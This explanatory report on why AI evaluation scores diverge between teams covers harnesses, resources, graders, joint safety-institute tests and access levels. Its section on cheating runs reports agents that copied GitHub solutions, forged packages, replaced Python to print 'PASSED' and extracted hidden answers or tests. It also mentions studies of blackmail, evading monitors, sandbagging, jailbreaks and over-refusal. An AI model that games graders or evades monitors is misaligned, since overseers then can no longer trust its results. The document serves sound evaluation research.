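Extra tokens seem to help only up to a point. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope when their workspace changes during a task, varied only the token budget. Each doubling up to four million tokens added 0.8 to 2.7 points. Raising the budget from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, although the agents still succeeded on only 7% to 12% of attempts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found negligible gains from a larger budget for one model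 on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges.

To check whether the token budget caused a low score, METR plots the score an agent would have had at each level of token use, counting any run still unfinished at that level as a failure. This needs no new runs. If the curve flattens before the limit, the budget probably isn't the cause. The curve for Opus 4.5 under Claude Code was still rising at 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The plot can mislead because METR's agents were told how many tokens they had left. An agent given a smaller budget may work differently, so cutting a long run short in the analysis doesn't quite reproduce a run with a lower limit.

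### Computing environment

An agent's commands run on a real machine, usually inside a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of memory and processing power. An agent can fail a task because the machine fails. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, by Anthropic, reports the most informative experiment on this problem. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

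Both sides used the same resource specification but enforced it differently. Container software has one setting for the amount of a resource it guarantees and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the specified value, so even a momentary spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that value temporarily. Under the rule for borderline cases, the enforcement method is the evaluator's choice until someone writes it into the specification.

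Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the three settings for which it gives the most detail:

| Limit relative to the specification | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (strict) | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
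| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the specification, mostly fixed problems with the test. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. In those runs, the agent had hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that wouldn't have worked.

Above three times, the extra resources made the test easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than 2 points must have come from runs that hadn't crashed. Anthropic explains that agents could now use approaches that need generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. On bn-fit-modify, a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python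 data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects both the scores and which model looks better.

The turning point is less certain than this description may suggest. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the first tripling had no effect on difficulty, and a real gain of about 2 points would fit the data. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models but didn't rigorously test models from other developers. On SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which makes sense because those tasks use fewer resources.

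*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a gain of about 5 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2 from removing the memory and time limits together. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks, including one that trains an image classifier and one that ports the video game Doom to another type of processor. This suggests that teams can check a disputed gap without re-running the whole benchmark. They list the tasks that passed in one evaluation and failed in the other, look in the logs for killed containers, and re-run only those tasks with higher limits.

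Anthropic recommends that a specification state both the amount of resources guaranteed to a container and the level at which the software kills it. The two should be close enough that scores at one differ from scores at the other only by noise. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until evaluators document and match these settings.

Internet access is also part of the environment, and it can affect a score more than memory does. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114 would lower a score on the 731 tasks by about 16 percentage points, if nothing else changed. Searching the logs for connections to code-hosting sites would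 reveal this cause.

### Tasks and their versions

Two teams can also run different tasks under the same test name. Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28, and released the repaired set as version 2.1. They ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores shifted by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions changed by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same.

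The repairs didn't help every system equally. Claude Opus 4.6 under Claude Code gained over 7 points more than expected from the general trend, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mattered little to agents that would have failed them anyway. An old score therefore can't be converted to the new version by adding the average gain. If both teams have results for each task, they can compare scores on only the 61 unchanged tasks. If the gap disappears on those tasks, the change of version probably caused it.

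Two teams that both ran version 2.0 may still have run slightly different tests if they ran it six months apart. In 12 of the 28 defective tasks, something outside the test that the task relied on, such as a software package or a web page, had changed after the test's release. Each of these changes also broke the reference solution, the known correct answer that comes with the task, so running that solution in both teams' copies exposes the problem.

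Running the reference solution can't expose a hidden requirement, because the solution already meets it. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample" and the instructions never mentioned removing the ending. None of the tested systems had solved the task before Dan and colleagues stated the requirement. Afterward, all five systems they tried solved it. To find such defects, they had a model read strong agents' failed runs and judge whether each rejected answer was reasonable. This flagged 39 tasks that a review of the task files alone had missed. Engineers then checked every flag from both reviews and rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks.

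### Prompts and scoring

A prompt and a scoring rule can each be sensible and still not fit together. The main example in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) uses ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. Five small downloadable models answered 500 of its questions under five different prompts. Accuracy averaged 79.6% over four of the prompts and 14.2% with the fifth, which asked the model to reason step by step. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that reasoning had made the models much worse at answering the questions.

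The scoring program read only the first character of each response and accepted only a letter from A to D, so it marked a response that began "Let's consider" wrong even if the correct answer came later. Karmakar and Chatterjee re-scored the same responses with a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". Average accuracy rose to 75.5%, recovering 93.8% of the loss.

A second repair appended the words "Final answer:" to each saved response and had the model choose one letter. This recovered 102.7% of the loss, so the models did about as well with step-by-step reasoning as without it. This isn't strictly re-scoring, because the model has to produce one more letter. The two repairs differed most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the first and 89.6% with the second. Qwen had sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit of 256 tokens, which caused errors in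 the search program's results, so the token limit accounted for part of this model's loss.

As with Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, scores below the level of guessing were a sign of the mismatch. All five models scored under 20% on these four-option questions. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1-7B's best and worst accuracy differed by 91.6 points between prompts on SST-2, which asks if a film review is positive or negative. Its worst score was therefore at most 8.4%, when guessing would get about 50%, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of its answers.

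Coding tests can have the same problem. The original grader for SWE-bench Pro sometimes couldn't install the hidden tests because the agent had legitimately edited one of the same files. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together lost 44 runs this way. A repaired grader avoided the problem without any change to the agents' work. When two human or model graders disagree about a borderline answer, the fault is harder to locate because there may be no correct verdict to compare theirs with.

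### Runs in which the model cheated

A grader can also accept work that it should reject. The original SWE-bench Pro grader ran in the same container that the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could replace the container's Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and get full marks without fixing anything. They now copy the agent's changes into a fresh container and grade them there. In a few runs, agents that couldn't download a missing software package forged one, and their work passed in the original container but failed in the fresh one. Grading the same saved work in both containers shows how much of a score depends on such tricks.

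Sometimes the teams agree that a model cheated but disagree on how to score the cheating. That is why METR calculated the three time horizons mentioned earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests it would face.

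| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because very few long tasks determine them. METR predicts how the chance of success changes with task length and derives the time horizon from that trend. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The 71-hour estimate therefore depends largely on extending the trend beyond the remaining tasks.

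Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task legitimately, which understates the model's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Discarding the attempts would be neutral only if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks. METR's standard method is the most sensible choice for a published trend, as long as readers treat 11.3 hours as an estimate of demonstrated honest performance. The best way to estimate the model's full ability is to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

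METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Two teams could therefore use the same rule for handling cheating and still get different time horizons, because one team's instructions led the model to cheat more. METR relied on other evidence for its overall judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

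### Which test is right

Teams that know which part of the test caused the gap may still disagree about which setting to use, as happened with Astra. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, the fair basis for comparing models from different developers. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

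ARC Prize originally chose a minimal harness to avoid measuring the ingenuity of harness writers. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a much weaker one against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about the games and are available to any developer who pays for OpenAI's service. OpenAI argues that evaluations should turn these features on because its own products use them.

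A common harness can also be unfair. If one model learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning and another didn't, a harness that discards reasoning will handicap the first model more. Like Astra, Claude Opus 5 has scored much higher with a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took it from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

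The choice of harness should depend on what the score is for. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most current systems can do. Tuning a harness for each model makes the models difficult to compare, and repeated tuning on the same tasks can raise the score without improving the model's general ability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by tuning on separate tasks. But a low score under a minimal harness is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, so a standard harness alone is a bad basis for deciding that a model is safe to release without extra protections.

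Suppose the developer's harness accounts for the whole gap in the invented case. The 70% score is then the better guide to whether the model needs the protections promised above 60%, as long as the developer didn't tune the harness on the test's tasks. The 50% score is better for ranking the model against its rivals if they ran under the outside team's harness.

Mixing the two kinds of score serves neither purpose. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage and later pointed out that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol's 38.3% under OpenAI's settings isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize describes as harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize now plans to publish results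 from both harnesses, each with its own label.

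## Gaps caused by the evaluator

If two teams match everything in the written specification, have the same access, and still get different scores on the same weights, the remaining possible causes are chance and the choices each team made for itself. Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore recorded such choices unusually clearly in November 2024, when they jointly tested one downloadable model.

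### Three institutes and one model

The institutes belong to the network now called NAAIMES. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how they ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. They wanted to learn how to test jointly, so it didn't matter that these benchmarks had become easy for current models. Their technical staff met weekly and wrote down the settings and prompts they chose.

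One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples before each problem and had it write out its reasoning. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
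| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | Not revised | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | Not revised | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written-out reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to token limits and to output parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore used all of them, about 83 more answers now counted as correct.

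The UK score stayed 1.6 points below the US score. The standard error of that difference is about 0.8, so chance is a possible but somewhat unlikely explanation. Only the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, and their scores ended up 0.2 points apart, so the UK team's examples are a plausible cause. Running those examples in the US setup would test this.

SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The teams scored the answers with F1, a measure that balances precision and recall. Here they deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The US team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time optimising its instructions for this benchmark. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the US team's evaluation than in the UK team's, and 5.2 points higher than in Singapore's.

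The GSM8K gap came from an error. Singapore's first score, 89.9, didn't measure what its team intended, so the team had good reason to withdraw it after reading the logs. The UK team had no such reason to withdraw its 73.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which correctly describes how the model does with a short, plain prompt. More debugging would not close the gaps between the three SQuAD scores. The teams could only agree on which prompt suits the question they want to answer, or publish the range of scores across prompts, as the institutes chose to do.

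A useful check is whether each team would still stand by its number after reading the other team's logs. Some cases will remain arguable. For example, a token limit is legitimate in a test of how efficiently a model solves problems, but it is a mistake in a test of mathematical ability if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes.

The SQuAD result also doesn't show which part of the prompt helped. The US prompt differed from the UK prompt in its use of reasoning, its instructions and the effort put into it, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 9.4 points.

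When teams debug because their scores disagree, they look hardest at the outlier and tend to stop once the scores agree, which leaves any fault they all share in place. Reading some transcripts from the team with the highest score is also worthwhile. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

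Measurement science distinguishes agreement within a team from agreement between teams. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one team repeats a measurement with the same method and equipment over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different teams measure the same thing with their own staff and equipment. The variances add up:

σ²(reproducibility) = σ²(between teams) + σ²(repeatability)

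If each team reports one score, an analyst can estimate the between-team term by taking the variance of the scores and subtracting the part that noise within each team would produce:

σ²(between teams) ≈ variance of the team scores − average squared standard error

The first GSM8K scores were 89.9, 94.8 and 96.4, and their variance is 11.5. The average squared standard error is (0.6² + 0.5²)/2, or about 0.3. Subtracting this from the variance leaves 11.2, whose square root is 3.3 points.

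| | Variance of the three scores | Noise within a team | Spread between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 11.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 points |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 points |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 points |

Fixing the parsing and the token limits removed about four fifths of the spread on GSM8K. The spread on SQuAD 2.0 is larger than the GSM8K spread was before those fixes, although nobody had made a mistake.

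Three teams are too few to estimate a spread precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. These figures therefore describe the three teams but are weak evidence about evaluators in general. Only Singapore revised its score. It also gave no ± value, so the calculation assumes that its noise was similar to that of the other two.

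The calculation also assumes that the ± values are standard errors. They probably are, because the usual formula for 1,319 questions gives 0.6 for the UK score and 0.5 for the US score. But that formula overstates the noise when teams use the same questions, as these three presumably did. If the true noise within a team was close to zero, the spread after debugging would be 0.9 points instead of 0.7.

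Repeated runs by every team would avoid this problem. The network's second exercise, in February 2025, included some repeated runs. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its safety tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore checked repeatability by running the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the runs consistent enough to use only one of each. Japan and Australia then checked reproducibility by independently running the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different serving environments.

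Teams that know both quantities can also judge whether more repeats are worth running, since repeats can't close a gap that comes mostly from differences between the teams.

### The third exercise and its shared baseline

In 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, and this time the institutes agreed on a common setup before varying anything. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. To test computer-security skills, teams from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models, anonymised as E and F, on the benchmarks Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The baseline was ten attempts per task at temperature 0.7, with 2.5 million tokens and access to Python and the Bash command line.

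Each institute then changed one setting at a time, choosing from temperature, token limit, agent prompt and tools. They analysed the results with HiBayES. To their surprise, most changes had no substantial effect. Neither adding reasoning instructions to the prompt nor removing Python or Bash made a significant difference. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any of the settings.

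The apparent conflict with the nine-point effect of prompting on SQuAD 2.0 may be due to differences between the prompts. The US team had optimised its SQuAD prompt for that benchmark, whereas the agent prompts in 2025 were modest variations on a working baseline. Python and Bash also overlap, so a model that loses one can often use the other. The institutes acknowledge that their statistical power was limited, so they could have missed effects of a few points.

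Model E's success rate fell at higher temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that two related settings, top-p and top-k, caused the difference. These settings stop a model from choosing very unlikely words, and both were on for Model F but off for Model E. Two teams could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still sample differently because one of them left top-p and top-k at their defaults.

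UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, adds that the agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. UK AISI suggests considering whether to exclude tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of a bug.

The decision to keep or exclude tasks where the agent met a bug could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and meets a bug on 24 of the 60 it fails. A team that keeps every task reports 40%, while a team that excludes those 24 reports 40 out of 76, or 53%. Re-scoring the saved runs would reveal the difference.

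### When graders disagree

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people and two grader models judged what the agents did. One grader model disagreed with the people on about 23% of cases on average, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the language. The other disagreed on about 28% on average, ranging from 23% to 41%.

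A disagreement rate doesn't show how far a score will move. If *a* is the share of runs that the model passes and the person fails, and *b* is the share with the opposite verdicts, then

disagreement rate = a + b

difference in pass rate = a − b

With 23% disagreement, the two pass rates could be identical or up to 23 points apart. The errors in this exercise probably didn't cancel out, because in most languages the grader models were more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both models were stricter. People judged that the two agents behaved safely on about 46% and 23% of tasks, so a lenient grader could have made the worse agent look much more like the better one.

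Some disagreements were mistakes by the grader models, which treated a task that involved moving money from stolen accounts to a personal account as harmless. Other disagreements came from an unclear rule. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, the human annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some grader models passed it because the harm was incomplete. Clearer instructions might fix this second kind of disagreement. The network rewrote its grading prompt after a first version defined failures but not passes.

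Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. The annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some marked unclear cases as "not applicable" more readily than others, who gave almost every run a pass or a fail. The pass rate was the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, so a "not applicable" lowered it as much as a fail.

In the second exercise, annotators sometimes changed their own verdict when they saw the same prompt again. A verdict could also depend on the annotator's country. One prompt tested whether a model would help to violate copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, which made the prompt invalid there. An annotator working under another country's law could reasonably have failed a response that the Canadian team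 would pass.

Vij and colleagues found less disagreement between people and their grader model in that exercise, which used conversations instead of agents. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. It usually arose when a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, because the grader model often detected only the warning.

A grader can be consistent and still be biased. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays at least three times each. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation doesn't detect this gap, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. In the terms of measurement science, the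 gap between models is poor reproducibility, while repeatability was good because each model mostly agreed with itself when it scored an essay again. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them steadier but no more accurate.

Two evaluators can correct for much of this by calibrating each grader on a common set of answers that people have already scored. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case he examined, calibration reduced the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Calibration corrects a grader's general harshness but not its disagreements about particular essays. It also has to be redone when the grader changes, since upgrading to a newer version moved scores by as much as 133 points.

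Essays differ greatly from agent transcripts, so the effects may not be the same size for transcripts. The method would still apply, and the teams could build their common set from transcripts that both have already discussed.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on the same day in August. Both ran their tests through the ordinary API, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models for the other's tests.

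*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. An agent based on Claude, Anthropic's own model, held over a thousand long simulated conversations with each of four OpenAI models and two Claude models. A Claude model then scored the conversations for behaviour such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also tested models in scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone, and tested whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

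OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the system prompt's instructions above the user's, whether they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed, for example by lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test.

Neither company claimed a like-for-like comparison, and both cited unequal access and greater familiarity with their own models as reasons. Anthropic used a text-only harness built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem, because some replayed conversations that people had written to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and Claude may have quite different weaknesses. Familiarity can therefore bias a comparison in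 either direction, since a team's harness tends to favour its own models, but its attacks also tend to work better on them.

Anthropic and OpenAI counted different kinds of refusal, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. In Anthropic's evaluation, which counted refusals of harmless requests in high-stakes scenarios, Bowman and colleagues found that o3 refused needlessly more often than any other model, in about 4% of transcripts, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI counted how often a model without web search declined to answer a factual question, and found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 refused far less. Putting both results in a single "refusal rate" column would make them look like a disagreement between evaluators.

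The two evaluations disagreed about misuse. Bowman and colleagues rated OpenAI's o4-mini worse than the best Claude models at resisting misuse, although their overall summary was more favorable to it. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, o4-mini did better than the Claude models. When OpenAI's staff read the responses on one of these tests, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the lead that o3 and o4-mini had over Claude. The automated grader had often marked polite redirections as compliance, and Claude redirected more often. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with disabilities without saying so. Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria, and the grader counted this as a failure.

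Anthropic also used a second Claude-based agent, which held many short conversations instead of the long ones its main agent held. This second agent found no advantage for o3 over the Claude models. Anthropic got different results for o3 from two of its own methods, so a disagreement between companies need not come from who ran the test. Because each company used its own tests, much of this exchange compares tests rather than evaluators.

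Both companies found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than o3. Because they used very different methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Unequal skill

A team that is better at elicitation will get more out of the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities, given enough effort, but not upper bounds. If one team gets 50% and another gets 70% by legitimate means, the model can do at least as well as the 70% suggests. The 50% doesn't contradict this, because the first team may have stopped too early.

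It is less clear how much the evaluator's skill matters in practice. The SQuAD result suggests it can make a difference of almost ten points. But METR's general-purpose harnesses did about as well as the developers' own agents, and the prompt changes in the third joint exercise had no significant effect. Skill probably helps most when a model can do a task but misunderstands what it requires. It should help little when the tasks are far too hard, as most of Cybench was for Models E and F.

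To measure the effect, each team can record its score on a set of practice tasks after every day of prompt tuning. If the outside team's score is still rising when its two days end, lack of time is a likely cause of its lower result. If the score levelled off on the first day, another month would probably not have closed the gap. The teams can then run both teams' final prompts on the real test to see how many points the difference in skill accounted for.

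### Incentives and selective reporting

A developer gains from a high score on a test of useful skills and a low score on a test of dangerous ones. The low score is easier to arrange because it takes only a half-hearted effort at elicitation. Outside evaluators have interests too, since they may depend on the developer for access or payment and may get more attention for an alarming result than a dull one.

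The available evidence doesn't show widespread exaggeration. Epoch AI's check of eight developers found an average gap of under one point in the developers' favour, though on a test where developers want high scores. In the 2025 exchange, each company published results that flattered its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude did best at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it. OpenAI could also have preserved its lead on jailbreaks by leaving its grader's verdicts alone. The two companies were not especially friendly. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

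This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each company chose which of its tests to run, and each knew the other would publish on the same day. A developer evaluating its own model has no such check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each report gave useful details that the others left out, and readers cannot tell whether such omissions are innocent.

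Choosing which result to publish can create a gap even if the team conducts every run honestly. Suppose a team tries several equally good prompts, and chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five scores will be about 2.3 points above the true average, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above it. Another team that runs the test once will, on average, score lower by that amount. Rerunning the winning prompt exposes the effect, because the new score was not selected for being high.

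Developers also have limited reason to settle a dispute with an outside team. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports by outside evaluators and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Some companies may have acted without saying so. Still, a developer that can leave an unwelcome result unanswered has little to gain from paying for the re-runs that would explain it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more hopeful, describing independent evaluations as critical to safety and recommending ways to design them.

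Writing down the analysis in advance limits selective reporting by either side. Sunkavalli did this before collecting any data, and then reported that two of his predictions had failed. His planned comparison suggested that grader models let a general impression of an essay influence their separate marks at least as much as people do. He also reported that the evidence for this disappeared when he compared models and people on the same set of essays.

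### Different verdicts from the same data

Evaluators can agree on every score and still reach opposite verdicts, as OpenAI and ARC Prize nearly did over GPT-6 Astra's results under two harnesses. Even with a single score, they can disagree about the burden of proof. Suppose, as in the invented case, that a model solves 55 of 100 tasks and the threshold for extra protections is 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%. One evaluator may report that the model hasn't been shown to cross the threshold, and another that it can't be ruled out. Both are correct, but their reports lead to opposite decisions about the protections. Running more tasks would narrow the interval, but the evaluators should also agree beforehand whether the evidence has to show that the model crosses the threshold or that it doesn't.

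Two evaluations can also appear to differ because one of them was reported incorrectly. In the full report on the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E but not Model F, whereas UK AISI's summary of the report swaps the two models. The full report is more likely to be right, because its explanation in terms of top-p and top-k fits only that version. An analyst should check both accounts against the underlying results before looking for a deeper reason why two evaluators disagree.

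## Gaps caused by the level of access

An outside team can design and run its evaluation well and still get a lower score than the developer, because it can only test what the developer lets it use. Access determines which version of the model the team can test. A model with its filters off, or one that the team has fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples), behaves differently from the public version. Access also determines what the team can see, such as the text of the model's reasoning, and how much testing it can do before its time or query allowance runs out.

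These effects need different checks. Refusals lower the score. Hidden reasoning doesn't change the score but can change what people conclude from it. A short deadline makes results noisier and can make evaluators miss rare behaviour entirely.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues use three terms for levels of access, taken from earlier work by Stephen Casper and others. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. White-box access is full access, including activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each token. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

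Charnock and colleagues combine these terms with information and time to get three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, reasoning text, a helpful-only version, checkpoints from training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and other internals, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters |
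| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, harness design, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They believe these levels match three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They consider AL1 the minimum for a frontier model, but some evaluators have had less access than that. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

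The label alone doesn't show which permissions an evaluator had. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three labels but put raw reasoning text and system prompts in AL2. Two teams could both report AL1 access even though only one could read the model's reasoning. The comparison sheet should therefore have a row for each permission.

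### A worked example with refusals

The cleanest way to measure the effect of safeguards is for one team to run the same checkpoint on the same tasks with and without them.

Suppose an outside team runs 100 computer-security tasks on the public version of a model. The model solves 18, refuses 55 and fails 27. When the developer runs the same tasks with safeguards off, the model solves 41, a gap of 23 percentage points.

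The public version solved 18 of the 45 tasks it answered, or 40%. At that rate it would have solved 40 of the 100 tasks if it had refused none, close to the developer's 41. Refusals would then explain almost the whole gap, but only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the answered ones. This is doubtful, because filters react to how dangerous a request looks, and the tasks that look most dangerous may also be the hardest.

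The way to check is to split the safeguards-off result into the 45 tasks that the public version answered and the 55 that it refused:

23 = (solved among the 55 refused) + (solved among the 45 answered − 18)

The developer's total of 41 fits very different splits.

| If the refused tasks are | Solved of the 45 answered | Solved of the 55 refused | Points from refused tasks | Points from answered tasks |
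|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as hard | 18 (40%) | 23 (42%) | 23 | 0 |
| Harder | 30 (67%) | 11 (20%) | 11 | 12 |
| Easier | 10 (22%) | 31 (56%) | 31 | −8 |

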